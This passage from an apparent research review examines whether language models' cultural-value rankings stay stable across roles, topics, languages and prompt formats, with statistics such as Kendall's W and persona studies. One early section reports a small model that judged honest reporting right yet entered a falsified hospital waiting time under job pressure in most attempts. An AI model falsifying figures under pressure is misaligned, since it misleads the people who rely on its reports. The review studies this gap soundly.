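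How well stated values match decisions also depends on whether models may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, the correlation between stated values and decisions for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could decline to rank some pairs of values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could stay neutral in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few choices were left to build a ranking. The first result suggests that models have some firm priorities that carry over to decisions, and many weak ones that look firm only when models are forced to choose.

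Sometimes, though, a model acts against a judgement it makes consistently. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small models which action was right for a person in a difficult situation, and then put the models in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana's hospital will lose a bonus, and Dana may lose their job, unless the reported waiting time is below 30 minutes. The true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. Without the bonus and the threat to the job, it no longer entered 29 in most attempts.

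Across the scenarios suitable for the test, this model took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap between judgement and action. The test detected no gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or in Tulu 3, which other developers trained from the same underlying Llama model. The gap therefore seems to depend on the later stages of training.

The models could reason before judging but had to act with a single letter, so the two tasks differed in more than the model's role. When Reblitz-Richardson let the two models with a gap think about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgements. However, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* that, across 4,941 scenarios, the dialogue written by models departed from their stated values even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

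Reasoning also doesn't always lead to the kinder action. In a separate set of scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, thinking about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

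## Whether the ranking of models survives when their scores move

A model's scores can change between settings while its rank among other models stays the same. Suppose three models choose the more secular of two options 20%, 40% and 60% of the time when giving advice, and 40%, 60% and 80% of the time when judging what someone else has done. Every score rises by 20 percentage points, but the ranking is unchanged. Psychologists call this *rank-order stability*. If real models behaved this way, tests of their values would measure something stable, even though no single score could be trusted.

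We can write the score of model $i$ in condition $c$ as

$$x_{ic} = \mu + a_i + b_c + g_{ic}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far the model generally stands above or below the others, $b_c$ is a shift that all the models share in that condition, and $g_{ic}$ is the model's own reaction to it. A shared shift can't change the ranking. Individual reactions can, especially among models whose general levels are close together.

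### Twenty models and 224 scenarios

*GYROval*, a test published in September 2026, scores models on versions of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Half of its scenarios ask the model to choose between a secular option and a religious or traditional one, and the other half between personal freedom and obedience. Both options are always defensible. A model's score is the share of its answers at the secular or "emancipative" end.

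The 224 scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, such as family, work and science, four roles, and eight narrower values, such as scepticism and equality. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour.

The 20 models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 and several Russian models. Two of the Russian models gave identical answers throughout, so the sample is effectively 19 models. The researchers asked each question at least 30 times at a temperature of 0, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. Eleven models also answered the questions in Russian translation, and in English at the temperature their makers recommend.

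### Measuring agreement between rankings

The researchers ranked the models separately in each condition and measured the agreement with Kendall's $W$. To calculate it, add up each model's ranks over the $m$ conditions, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

The three invented models have rank totals of 2, 4 and 6 over two conditions, so $S = 8$ and $W = 96/96 = 1$. If the second ranking reversed the first, every total would be 4 and $W$ would be 0.

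Unrelated rankings don't give a $W$ of 0 on average, however. If $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between pairs of conditions, then

$$W = \frac{1+(m-1)\bar\rho}{m}$$

When $m$ rankings are unrelated, their average correlation is 0 and $W = 1/m$. The chance level of $W$ is therefore 0.5 for two languages, 0.25 for four roles and 0.14 for seven topics. A $W$ of 0.5 shows real agreement across seven topics but is no better than chance across two languages. The average correlation is easier to compare because its chance level is always 0.

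| What changed | Axis | Chance $W$ | Observed $W$ | Average correlation | Attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Emancipative | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Role | Secular | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Topic | Emancipative | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Topic | Secular | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Language | Emancipative | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Language | Secular | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
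| Temperature | Emancipative | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Secular | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All eight observed values are higher than 95% of those from random rankings. Relative to what was attainable, role disturbed the ranking most and temperature least.

The last column accounts for each role and topic having its own scenarios. To estimate the best possible agreement, the researchers repeatedly swapped scenarios between roles, or between topics, and recalculated the correlation. The observed agreement was consistent with a perfectly stable ranking only for topic on the secular axis.

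The attainable correlations also show how little a ranking from one topic is worth, since each topic has only 16 scenarios per axis. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability grows with the length of a test. For seven sets of scenarios that correlate at 0.436 on the secular axis, it gives

$$\frac{7 \times 0.436}{1 + 6 \times 0.436} \approx 0.84$$

The same calculation gives 0.94 for the emancipative axis. A ranking from the whole test should therefore be fairly repeatable with new scenarios of the same kind.

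The researchers compare their correlations with human figures of 0.57 and 0.66, which Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) took, in *Stick to your Role!*, from studies that followed children for two years and young adults for eight. Kovač and colleagues warned that such comparisons favour the models, because years of growing up change people more than a new topic of conversation should change a model. On the secular axis, however, the highest attainable correlations were 0.56 and 0.44, so the models could not have reached the lower human figure even with a perfectly stable ranking.

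### How far the scores and ranks moved

The average score across all models and both axes was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour, a difference of 0.224. It ranged across topics from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family, a difference of 0.207.

Some of the difference between topics may come from the particular scenarios. Each topic has 32, so a difference of 0.207 amounts to six or seven scenarios, and a few lopsided ones could account for much of it. The difference between roles amounts to twelve or thirteen scenarios out of 56, which is harder to explain this way. But changing the role also changes what the question means. Someone can approve of a friend who defies a boss and still be unwilling to defy the boss on the friend's behalf.

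Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, while GPT-5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were always in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. The researchers report shifts of 9 to 14 places between roles there, but one of their examples, T-lite, moved 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

When models are nearly tied, small changes in score can cause large changes in rank. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of 15 models on German public-sector tasks, some models shifted by as many as ten places when the prompt changed, because a score difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could span several positions. Near-ties don't fully explain T-lite's move, though. Its emancipative score varied by 0.357 between roles, more than the 0.288 gap between the highest and lowest overall model scores.

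Models differed in how much their scores depended on the role. On the emancipative axis, the gap between a model's highest and lowest role ranged from 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 0.461 for GigaChat 2 Max. The researchers treat this sensitivity as a property of the model, but because the scenarios differ between roles, even a model that ignored its role would show a gap. With 28 scenarios per role and an average score of two-thirds, the standard error for each role is about 0.09, and such a model's expected gap across four roles is about 0.18. GigaChat's gap is well above that, while DeepSeek's is below it and may be so small partly by chance.

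Language had a smaller effect. In Russian, 10 of the 11 models moved towards the emancipative end, but the average change was only 0.029, and the English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90. In the Political Compass results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, by contrast, changing the language often reordered the models. The GYROval researchers had also found large language effects in an earlier study that used short questions about Hofstede's dimensions. They attribute the smaller effect in GYROval mainly to its detailed scenarios, though the two studies also used different models and theories of culture.

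### A similar W and the opposite conclusion

Trhlik and colleagues used Kendall's $W$ to compare the rankings of nine models across contexts and concluded that the ranking depended on the context. The models wrote about 100 topics in five ways: with no particular context, or as a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video blog script. Classifiers then scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. $W$ ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise and averaged 0.66.

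With five contexts, an average of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, which falls between GYROval's two figures for role, 0.35 and 0.65. The studies therefore found roughly similar agreement. Their conclusions differ mainly because GYROval compares the result with chance, while Trhlik and colleagues check whether the ranking stays the same.

In the free texts, scores on the five personality traits never varied by more than 1.6 percentage points across models and contexts, so a very small shift could reorder the models. Trhlik and colleagues describe these rankings as noisier than they look and don't take them as evidence of dramatic changes in behaviour. Their experiment measured emotions and personality, so it can't show whether rankings on cultural values are stable.

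Their main experiments give stronger evidence that context matters. Five models chose between countries or outcomes, for example by saying which of two countries was more democratic or had cooler people. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 37% of the tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. Some shifts appeared in all five models. They all favoured countries of the Global South more when writing for a video blog and those of the Global North more when given no context, so a prompt without context is not a neutral baseline.

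A model's own priorities can also change with context. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog, and for none in the other contexts. A ranking of models on a single axis can't show this kind of change.

### Preferring the second option

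A ranking might also stay stable because models consistently favor options in a particular position. GYROval always presents the options in the same order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that a program could classify by the options' wording. A preference for the second option would therefore raise a model's score in every role, topic and language.

Imagine two models with the same values and no leaning on 30% of the scenarios. If one always takes the second option in these cases and the other always takes the first, their scores will differ by about

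$$0.3 \times (0.915 - 0.085) \approx 0.25$$

This is almost as large as the difference of 0.288 between the highest and lowest of the 20 real models. The two imagined models would keep their order in every condition, which would count as agreement under $W$.

A preference for one answer position can't explain all the results, because many models' answers changed substantially with the role. But the three models whose scores varied least between roles on both axes, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also picked the second option most often. Either firm values or a strong preference for the second position would produce high, steady scores.

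The researchers tried both orders of the options in a pilot and found no substantial effect, but their records don't include the number of scenarios, the models or the size of the effect. They plan to repeat the test with some models in both orders. That would correct for a preference for one position, but not for a preference for longer or more cautious options. The second option is slightly longer on average and contains almost twice as many hedging words, and changing its position wouldn't change that.

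The researchers also used only one prompt template. They describe the rankings as robust to variations in prompt wording but never tested paraphrases. Rewording would not change the ranking if it shifted every model's scores equally, but that isn't a safe assumption. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), a reworded prompt barely changed GPT-5.4's questionnaire scores but had stronger effects on some other models.

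### Evidence from inside the models

Evidence from inside the models might show whether their choices depend on values or on habits. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, as the model processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers which option the model will choose.

GYROval used probes to predict the choices of four open models on 60 scenarios per axis. The probes were right 68% to 97% of the time, compared with 52% to 90% for always guessing the model's more common choice. The smallest advantage, for Google's Gemma 2 on the emancipative axis, was four scenarios out of 60. GYROval also chose the best layer using the same data on which it reported accuracy, which makes the probes look better than they are.

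They then tested whether changing the activations would change the choices. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of choice and inserted this "value direction" while the model processed a scenario. At the most effective layer, this reversed between 50% and 100% of the choices, depending on the model and axis. Directions sometimes also worked in another model. The secular direction from T-lite reversed all nine choices tested in Qwen3, but the one from Qwen3 reversed only one of nine in T-lite. This difference is unlikely to be chance, though nine scenarios are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

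The researchers see these results as strong support for the test's validity. But since the secular or emancipative option usually came second, a direction for "secular" may largely represent "second option". A probe could succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write. In three of the four models, the intervention also worked best at the first layer, before the model had done much processing of the scenario, so it doesn't seem to change a judgement about values.

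The researchers selected 40 control scenarios that could have shown whether the directions were specific to values, but never extracted the activations for them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) explains the problem for moral judgements, where a component that seems moral may respond to the word "morally" or play the same part in judging etiquette and prudence.

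Dang and colleagues controlled better for the position of the options. They put the options in random order and derived their directions from the options' wording, not from the model's choices. In three small models, adding a direction moved the choices towards one end of a cultural axis, and subtracting it moved them towards the other. A habit of choosing a particular letter can't easily explain these shifts.

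However, the directions also moved models along the other axis, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit along the intended one. Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are correlated across countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real connection between the values. The directions could also represent something broader, such as a preference for whichever option sounds more modern.

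### Why a ranking can't show a match

Suppose people in some community choose the secular option 60% of the time in the advice scenarios. The third of the three invented models matches them, with a score of 0.6. When the models judge someone else's behaviour, the third model's score rises to 0.8 and the second model's score is 0.6. The third model still matches the community if the community's score also rises by 0.2 in those scenarios. If the community's score stays the same, the second model becomes the better match, even though the ranking of the models hasn't changed.

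The usual statistics separate the two claims. If $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the variances of the general differences between models, the shared shifts and the individual reactions, the reliability of a score from one condition is

$$\text{relative} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_g^2} \qquad \text{absolute} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

For the invented models the variances are 0.04, 0.02 and 0, so relative reliability is 1 but absolute reliability is 0.67. The claim "Model A is more secular than model B" requires relative reliability, while "Model A matches community C" requires absolute reliability because it compares a score with a fixed value. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which examines how seven providers' models score texts, likewise treats absolute reliability as the relevant kind when researchers apply fixed thresholds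 or compare scores across studies. The GYROval researchers have not yet estimated these variances for their test.

They also didn't give the scenarios to any people, so they have no community's score to compare with a model's. They decline to place their models on the world cultural map because a share of choices isn't in the same units as a country's position on it.

Collecting human answers would not solve every problem. Survey researchers disagree about *measurement invariance*, which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) defines as whether an instrument can accurately compare values across cultures. According to *GYROval*, earlier research found that the survey index behind its emancipative axis fails this test, so the same score may reflect somewhat different attitudes in two countries.

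A ranking can still identify the model closest to a community if the community is known to score above or below all the models. If people in every role chose the emancipative option less often than any model did, the lowest-ranked model would be the nearest on that axis, however much the models' scores moved together. GPT-5 would then be a better starting point for that community than Claude Sonnet 4.5, provided the difference between them isn't just a preference for the second option. The ranking would not show how far GPT-5 was from the community.

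## Answers given on behalf of a named community

Developers can use *cultural prompting*, which means telling a model which community to answer for, instead of looking for a model that already resembles that community. If this works, a system might meet a community-relative target without having a suitable stance of its own. But its answers would have to depend on which community the prompt names, not on how the request is worded.

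Suppose people in country A, asked how justifiable divorce is, answer 3 out of 10 on average, and people in country B answer 7 on average. A model then answers on behalf of each country, with the request worded in two different ways.

| | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Model, first wording | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Model, second wording | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The *direction* of the difference is stable and correct, since the model puts B above A under both wordings. The *size* of the difference is unstable, because it doubles from 2 to 4. The *position* of the answers is wrong under both wordings. Even with the second wording, where the size is exactly right, both countries are placed 2 points too high. A researcher could use this model to learn which country accepts divorce more readily, but it would be a poor basis for a system meant to follow the values of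 country A.

### How far prompted answers are from people's

Khan and colleagues tested position by having their five models answer 180 survey questions on behalf of 15 countries, using two prompts. One was an instruction to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that the answer came from the perspective of a typical person there. The other came from DSPy, a program that searches for effective prompts, and included example questions with human answers.

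They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between two lists $x$ and $y$ as

$$D(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}$$

Khan and colleagues then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between two countries. A ratio of 1 would mean the models were as far from people as one country is from another. The ratio was 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one, or 5.66 and 1.38 for the closest single model. They conclude that another country's people are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to speak for that country.

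The ratio of 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. Multiplying by 6.14 gives 0.99, which would put the models at the opposite end of the scale from people on almost every question. Even if 0.114 is the typical difference between two countries, the models would be about 0.70 away from people. A model that picked options at random would be at most 0.62 away, however extreme the national averages were. A scoring problem, such as mismatched scales, may therefore have inflated the ratio.

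The figure of 1.94 is more plausible. It means the models' answers are about 0.31 from people's, or just under one step on a four-point question. Some of this distance may be unavoidable, because a model has to pick a single option while a national average usually falls between two. A model that always picked the option nearest to the right country's average would still have a ratio of about 0.6.

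Neither ratio measures instability. A model could give the same answers for Japan under every wording and still be far from the answers Japanese people give. It could also reproduce every difference between countries while being wrong by the same amount everywhere, like the model in the divorce example under the second wording. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 suggests that the prompt matters, but the optimised prompt gave the models extra information, so it wasn't just a rewording. The instruction to convince readers may also have encouraged exaggeration.

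Khan and colleagues also tested whether agreement on a few cultural dimensions predicts agreement on the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models, which answered Hofstede's questionnaire on each country's behalf. A program then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again by every smaller selection of dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping little better than chance.

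The same was true of the countries' real scores, so this isn't a fault of the models. Hofstede's dimensions are meant to describe different things, and a country's score on individualism is a poor predictor of its score on indulgence. This matters for testing, because a model that answers well for a community on one topic may answer badly on another.

### Eight ways of asking for a Saudi or an American

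Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested stability more directly in *Calibrated to Whom?*, using JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option instead of text, so there are no refusals and no written replies to classify. The researchers gave it Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic. It answered as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas matched for age and gender, and with no persona.

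They used eight prompt formats. One followed TypeSafe's recommended format, and another imitated a typical chatbot prompt. The rest varied the chatbot prompt, for instance by reversing the options, describing the respondent in the third person, or putting the instruction in one language and the question in the other. They ran each prompt 30 times, which gave 288,000 answers in total. Answers to the same prompt were nearly identical, so chance explains very little of the differences between formats.

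Hofstede's formulas include constants that researchers choose for themselves, and nobody has published the ones behind the national scores. Asseri and Asseri therefore couldn't test position. Instead they subtracted the American personas' scores from the Saudi personas' scores, which cancels the constants, and compared the result with the difference between the two countries' published scores. If $d$ is the list of JEV's six differences and $h$ the list of published ones, their two main measures are

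$$\text{share} = \frac{d\cdot h}{\|h\|^2} \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \frac{\|d-h\|}{\|h\|}$$

The share is how far JEV's answers move in the published direction, where 100% is the full distance. The discrepancy also counts movement in other directions. A model that gave the same answers for both countries would have a share of 0% and a discrepancy of 100%.

The overall direction was the same in all eight formats and both languages, but the size varied. The share ranged from 87% to 107% in English and from 42% to 72% in Arabic, where the third-person format produced the lowest figure. Reversing the options made little difference, lowering the English share by 7 percentage points and raising the Arabic one by 3. Several formats differ by only one element, so the eight are not independent tests.

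The table shows the Saudi score minus the American score on each dimension.

| Dimension | Published scores | Recommended format, English | Chatbot prompt, English | Chatbot prompt, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 | +44.9 | +23.4 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | −80.0 | −57.9 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 | +23.7 | +8.4 |
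| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −31.7 | −16.7 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 | −60.6 | −64.4 |

A stable overall direction can hide a consistent error on one dimension. JEV portrayed Saudis as less long-term oriented than Americans in every format and both languages, whereas the published scores show them as slightly more so. This error has little effect on the overall direction because power distance and individualism account for 83% of the squared length of $h$. A model that gets those two right will point in roughly the right direction whatever its answers on the other four dimensions.

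The discrepancy was between 58% and 74% in English and between 60% and 74% in Arabic, so JEV's differences were far from the published ones even where the share was close to 100%. But the published scores are an uncertain standard, since they come from different surveys and years. A second set of Saudi scores that Asseri and Asseri used puts the difference in indulgence at −54, which makes JEV's answers on that dimension look much better. It also puts the difference in long-term orientation at only +1, so it is doubtful which country really scores higher on that dimension.

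#### The language of the questions

Asseri and Asseri mixed languages to separate the effect of the persona instruction from that of the questions. With English questions, the share was 103.5% when the instruction was in English and 97.2% when it was in Arabic. With Arabic questions, it was 71.6% and 70.2%. On average, translating the questions into Arabic lowered the share by about 30 points, while translating the instruction lowered it by about 4, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

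Much of the loss came from statements about hierarchy and rules. In English, JEV's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones that employees should never break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic the two gave almost the same answer. Since there was only one Arabic version of the questionnaire, the cause could be the language itself or the translator's choice of words. As with the Political Compass Test, translating the statements may change their meaning.

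Adding an age and a gender to personas that had only a nationality also weakened the national difference. The share fell from 96% to 85% in English and from 81% to 57% in Arabic. Each Saudi persona had an American counterpart of the same age and gender, so the extra details should not have favoured either country. The model seems to have given nationality less weight when personas included other details.

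#### When the direction reverses

JEV's test was easy in one respect, because Saudi Arabia and the United States differ a great deal. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer as survey respondents from 30 European countries. On some questions the models ranked the countries backwards. Most prompts gave the answer scale only as digits, such as "0-10". Naming the ends of the scale in words removed the reversals.

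This shows that the format can change the direction of a difference between countries as well as its size. However, the model can't tell from a bare range of numbers which end means agreement. If 1 stands for "agree strongly" and the model assumes that 5 does, it will reverse the order of the countries even if it knows what people there think. The question is incomplete without the missing words, so this reversal is weaker evidence of instability than one between two complete questions would be.

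### Three ways of naming a country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared three ways of mentioning a country to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. For Jordan, for example, the prompt said "I am from Jordan", told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how it thought someone from Jordan would answer. The researchers asked 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, using a main language of each.

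They measured how far each answer moved from the model's own English answer and how much closer it came to the answers of people in the country. Both measures use a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the "closer" columns means that the model's answers moved away from people's answers.

| Model | "I am from": moved | "I am from": closer | "As if you are from": moved | "As if you are from": closer | "Someone from": moved | "Someone from": closer |
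|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Every model's answers moved furthest when the prompt asked for a prediction. That prompt also brought GPT-5.4's answers closer, by more than twice as much as the prompt that asked it to role-play. Claude's answers moved further with each prompt but came no closer.

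A model that ignored "I am from Jordan" would not be unstable, because that prompt doesn't ask it to speak for Jordanians. The other two prompts are closer to paraphrases, since both ask for the answer a person from Jordan would give. A model that used the same picture of Jordanians for both should give similar results, but three of the four models didn't. The wording may have contributed, because every prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option that best matched "your view", which fits playing a part better than making a prediction.

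Some of the movement does not come from naming a country, because translating the questions without naming one also moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average. The total number of responses works out to one per question for each model, country and prompt, so there is no way to tell how much of the movement was due to chance.

The gains in closeness are larger than they look, because the researchers compared one answer from the model with the whole spread of answers in a country, and no single answer can match everyone when people disagree. If a quarter of a population chose each option on a four-point scale, the best possible answer would be 0.33 away. GPT-5.4's average distance under the prediction prompt was 0.27, so much of the remaining distance may be due to disagreement among people rather than error by the model.

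Wording mattered much less in another experiment. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tried 14 instructions for answering as someone from a given country and found only a modest effect on the average error. One instruction told the model to prefer moderate answers when uncertain, another told it to be decisive and avoid the middle of the scale, and one asked for a prediction, as in the July test.

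The similar errors suggest that, among reasonable instructions, no wording is much worse than the others at matching people on average, which is useful to anyone choosing a prompt. But a user who rephrased the request might still get a different answer. If a country's average is 5, for example, answers of 4 and 6 are equally wrong.

### Whether a persona survives a conversation

In most of these experiments, models answer one question at a time, but a chatbot that speaks for a community would have to stay in that role through a conversation. Kovač and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 21 models that are now old. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people, such as Gandhi and Marilyn Monroe. A second copy of the model played a user and started a conversation about chess, grammar, a joke, a poem or the Battle of Hastings. After three messages, the model filled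 in the Portrait Values Questionnaire as its persona.

These topics should not affect whether Gandalf values tradition more than Gollum does. The researchers ranked the personas on each value after each conversation and correlated the rankings. The most stable model, a version of Mixtral, had an average correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the famous people. Its correlation for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15 when the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43.

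Each character's ranking of the ten values stayed steady, even in long conversations, but Kovač and colleagues found that the characters drifted towards the same set of values. They suspect that later training pulls models back towards the role of a helpful assistant, and that it may be especially hard for such models to keep playing villains.

A persona can therefore look stable when tested alone because the model has stopped playing it. To catch this, a test of stability needs at least two communities and has to check whether the difference between them survives. (Nobody should assume that the Mixtral figures apply to countries or to current models. A nationality may be easier to keep up than a wizard, or it may fade faster because it is less distinctive.)

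Communities don't always rank their values the same way. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* draws on responses from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who said which values should take priority in realistic situations. Their priorities could reverse from one topic to another, and their questionnaire answers predicted these priorities only weakly. A model answering for Koreans should fill in a questionnaire the same way after a chat about chess as after a joke. But if it ranks values differently in a question about family and one about work, it may be representing Koreans correctly.

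## What it would take for a model to hold a cultural stance

People's survey answers change too, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what that shows. Their explanations are partly useful for understanding language models.

### Why people's answers change

In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions, such as whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

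The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such questions and politely pick an answer almost at random. Researchers call these answers *non-attitudes*. Converse assumed that everyone else has a fixed view. If a share $s$ of people always repeat their answer, and the rest match by chance 30% of the time, then

$$s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.5$$

and $s$ is about 0.29. On this account, seven in ten people were guessing.

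Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that nearly everyone has a stable attitude, but vague survey questions measure it badly. His account fits the same figures equally well.

Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. They think most people hold conflicting *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. One teacher in their study wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The answers contradicted each other, but each expressed something the teacher believed.

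Suppose 60% of such a person's considerations favour one side of a yes-or-no question. If only one consideration comes to mind each time, the probability of repeating an answer is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, barely above chance. If 25 come to mind, it is about 0.74. The same mix of opinions produces steadier answers when the person draws on more of it. Yet when Zaller and Feldman had people think aloud about an issue before answering, their answers did not become clearly more reliable, so step-by-step reasoning may not steady a model's answers either.

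People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In one Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many experiments of this kind, which Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) summarises. The best known concerns public speeches against democracy. In 1940, 54% of Americans said the United States should forbid them, but when asked whether it should allow them, only 25% said yes. By the 1970s, nearly 80% opposed forbidding the speeches and about 55% favoured allowing them. The two wordings still gave different results at any one time, but both showed a large shift towards tolerance. Schuman and Presser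 also found that about 30% of people would give an opinion on a proposed law they knew nothing about, unless the question offered "don't know" as an answer. Many of them made a reasonable guess about what the law was, so even these answers weren't random.

If bad questions cause the instability, averaging over several questions should reduce it. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), Freeder, Lenz and Turney used four economic questions that the same Americans answered in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years rose from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61 for all four. But they point out that averaging reduces random variation from any source, including variation in the opinions themselves. So they divided respondents by whether they knew where the presidential candidates stood. The correlation was 0.88 among those who placed the candidates correctly on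 all four issues and 0.36 among those who got all four wrong. Both groups answered the same questions, so question wording can't be the main source of the difference.

Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues. But *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* uses a different statistical method on surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and reports a surprising degree of stability, including among less sophisticated voters. In a later paper, Zaller also accepts that some attitudes are harder to shape than the 1992 theory implied.

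Unstable opinions can also coexist with stable values. *Measurement and Analysis of Public Opinion* (2022) distinguishes attitudes, which help people judge particular public matters, from values, which are more general moral orientations. Someone who cares deeply about both family and independence may waver for years on whether divorce should be easier, and this wavering doesn't show that they lack values.

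### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Changes in question wording that affect people's answers don't reliably affect models' answers, and models are affected by some changes that people ignore. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* compares nine models' answers to 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people, such as using "forbid" instead of "not allow". Others differed only in spelling errors, which don't change people's answers. None of the models followed the human pattern on all five kinds of bias, and all nine changed their answers significantly when the questions contained spelling errors. People are also easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models were not. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones would need to be tested before applying these results to them.

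A deeper difference is what counts as a consideration. When Zaller and Feldman asked people what went through their minds as they answered, the reasons correlated with the answers at about 0.7. The teacher switched sides in response to a different reason. A model that switches because the secular option moved from A to B has not weighed anything to do with religion. If all of its instability were like this, calling it "ambivalent" would be far too generous. The comparison with the teacher is much better if the model switches because the prompt mentions a grieving family.

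Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can ask the same model every version of a question in separate conversations, hundreds of times. People remember their earlier answers, so most of the human experiments gave each wording to a different group. Those experiments show that the public's answers changed with the wording, but not which individuals would have answered differently.

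Schuman's (2012) conclusion about polls also applies to models. *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* warns against both "survey fundamentalism", which takes percentages as a literal picture of opinion, and "survey cynicism", which dismisses polls as worthless because wording affects them.

### Three explanations for a model's answers

Suppose a model gives advice in half of a test's questions, judges other people's behaviour in the other half, and picks the more secular option 60% of the time overall. It might always pick the first option, if the secular option comes first in 60% of the questions. It might have a mild secular leaning that each wording measures with some error. Or it might have a different stance in each role, in which case the percentage should differ between the two roles. The table shows invented results for the three cases, before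 and after the researchers balance the order of the options.

| Role and test | No stance | One stance, measured with error | A stance for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, original order | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Judge, original order | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Adviser, balanced order | 50% | 60% | 80% |
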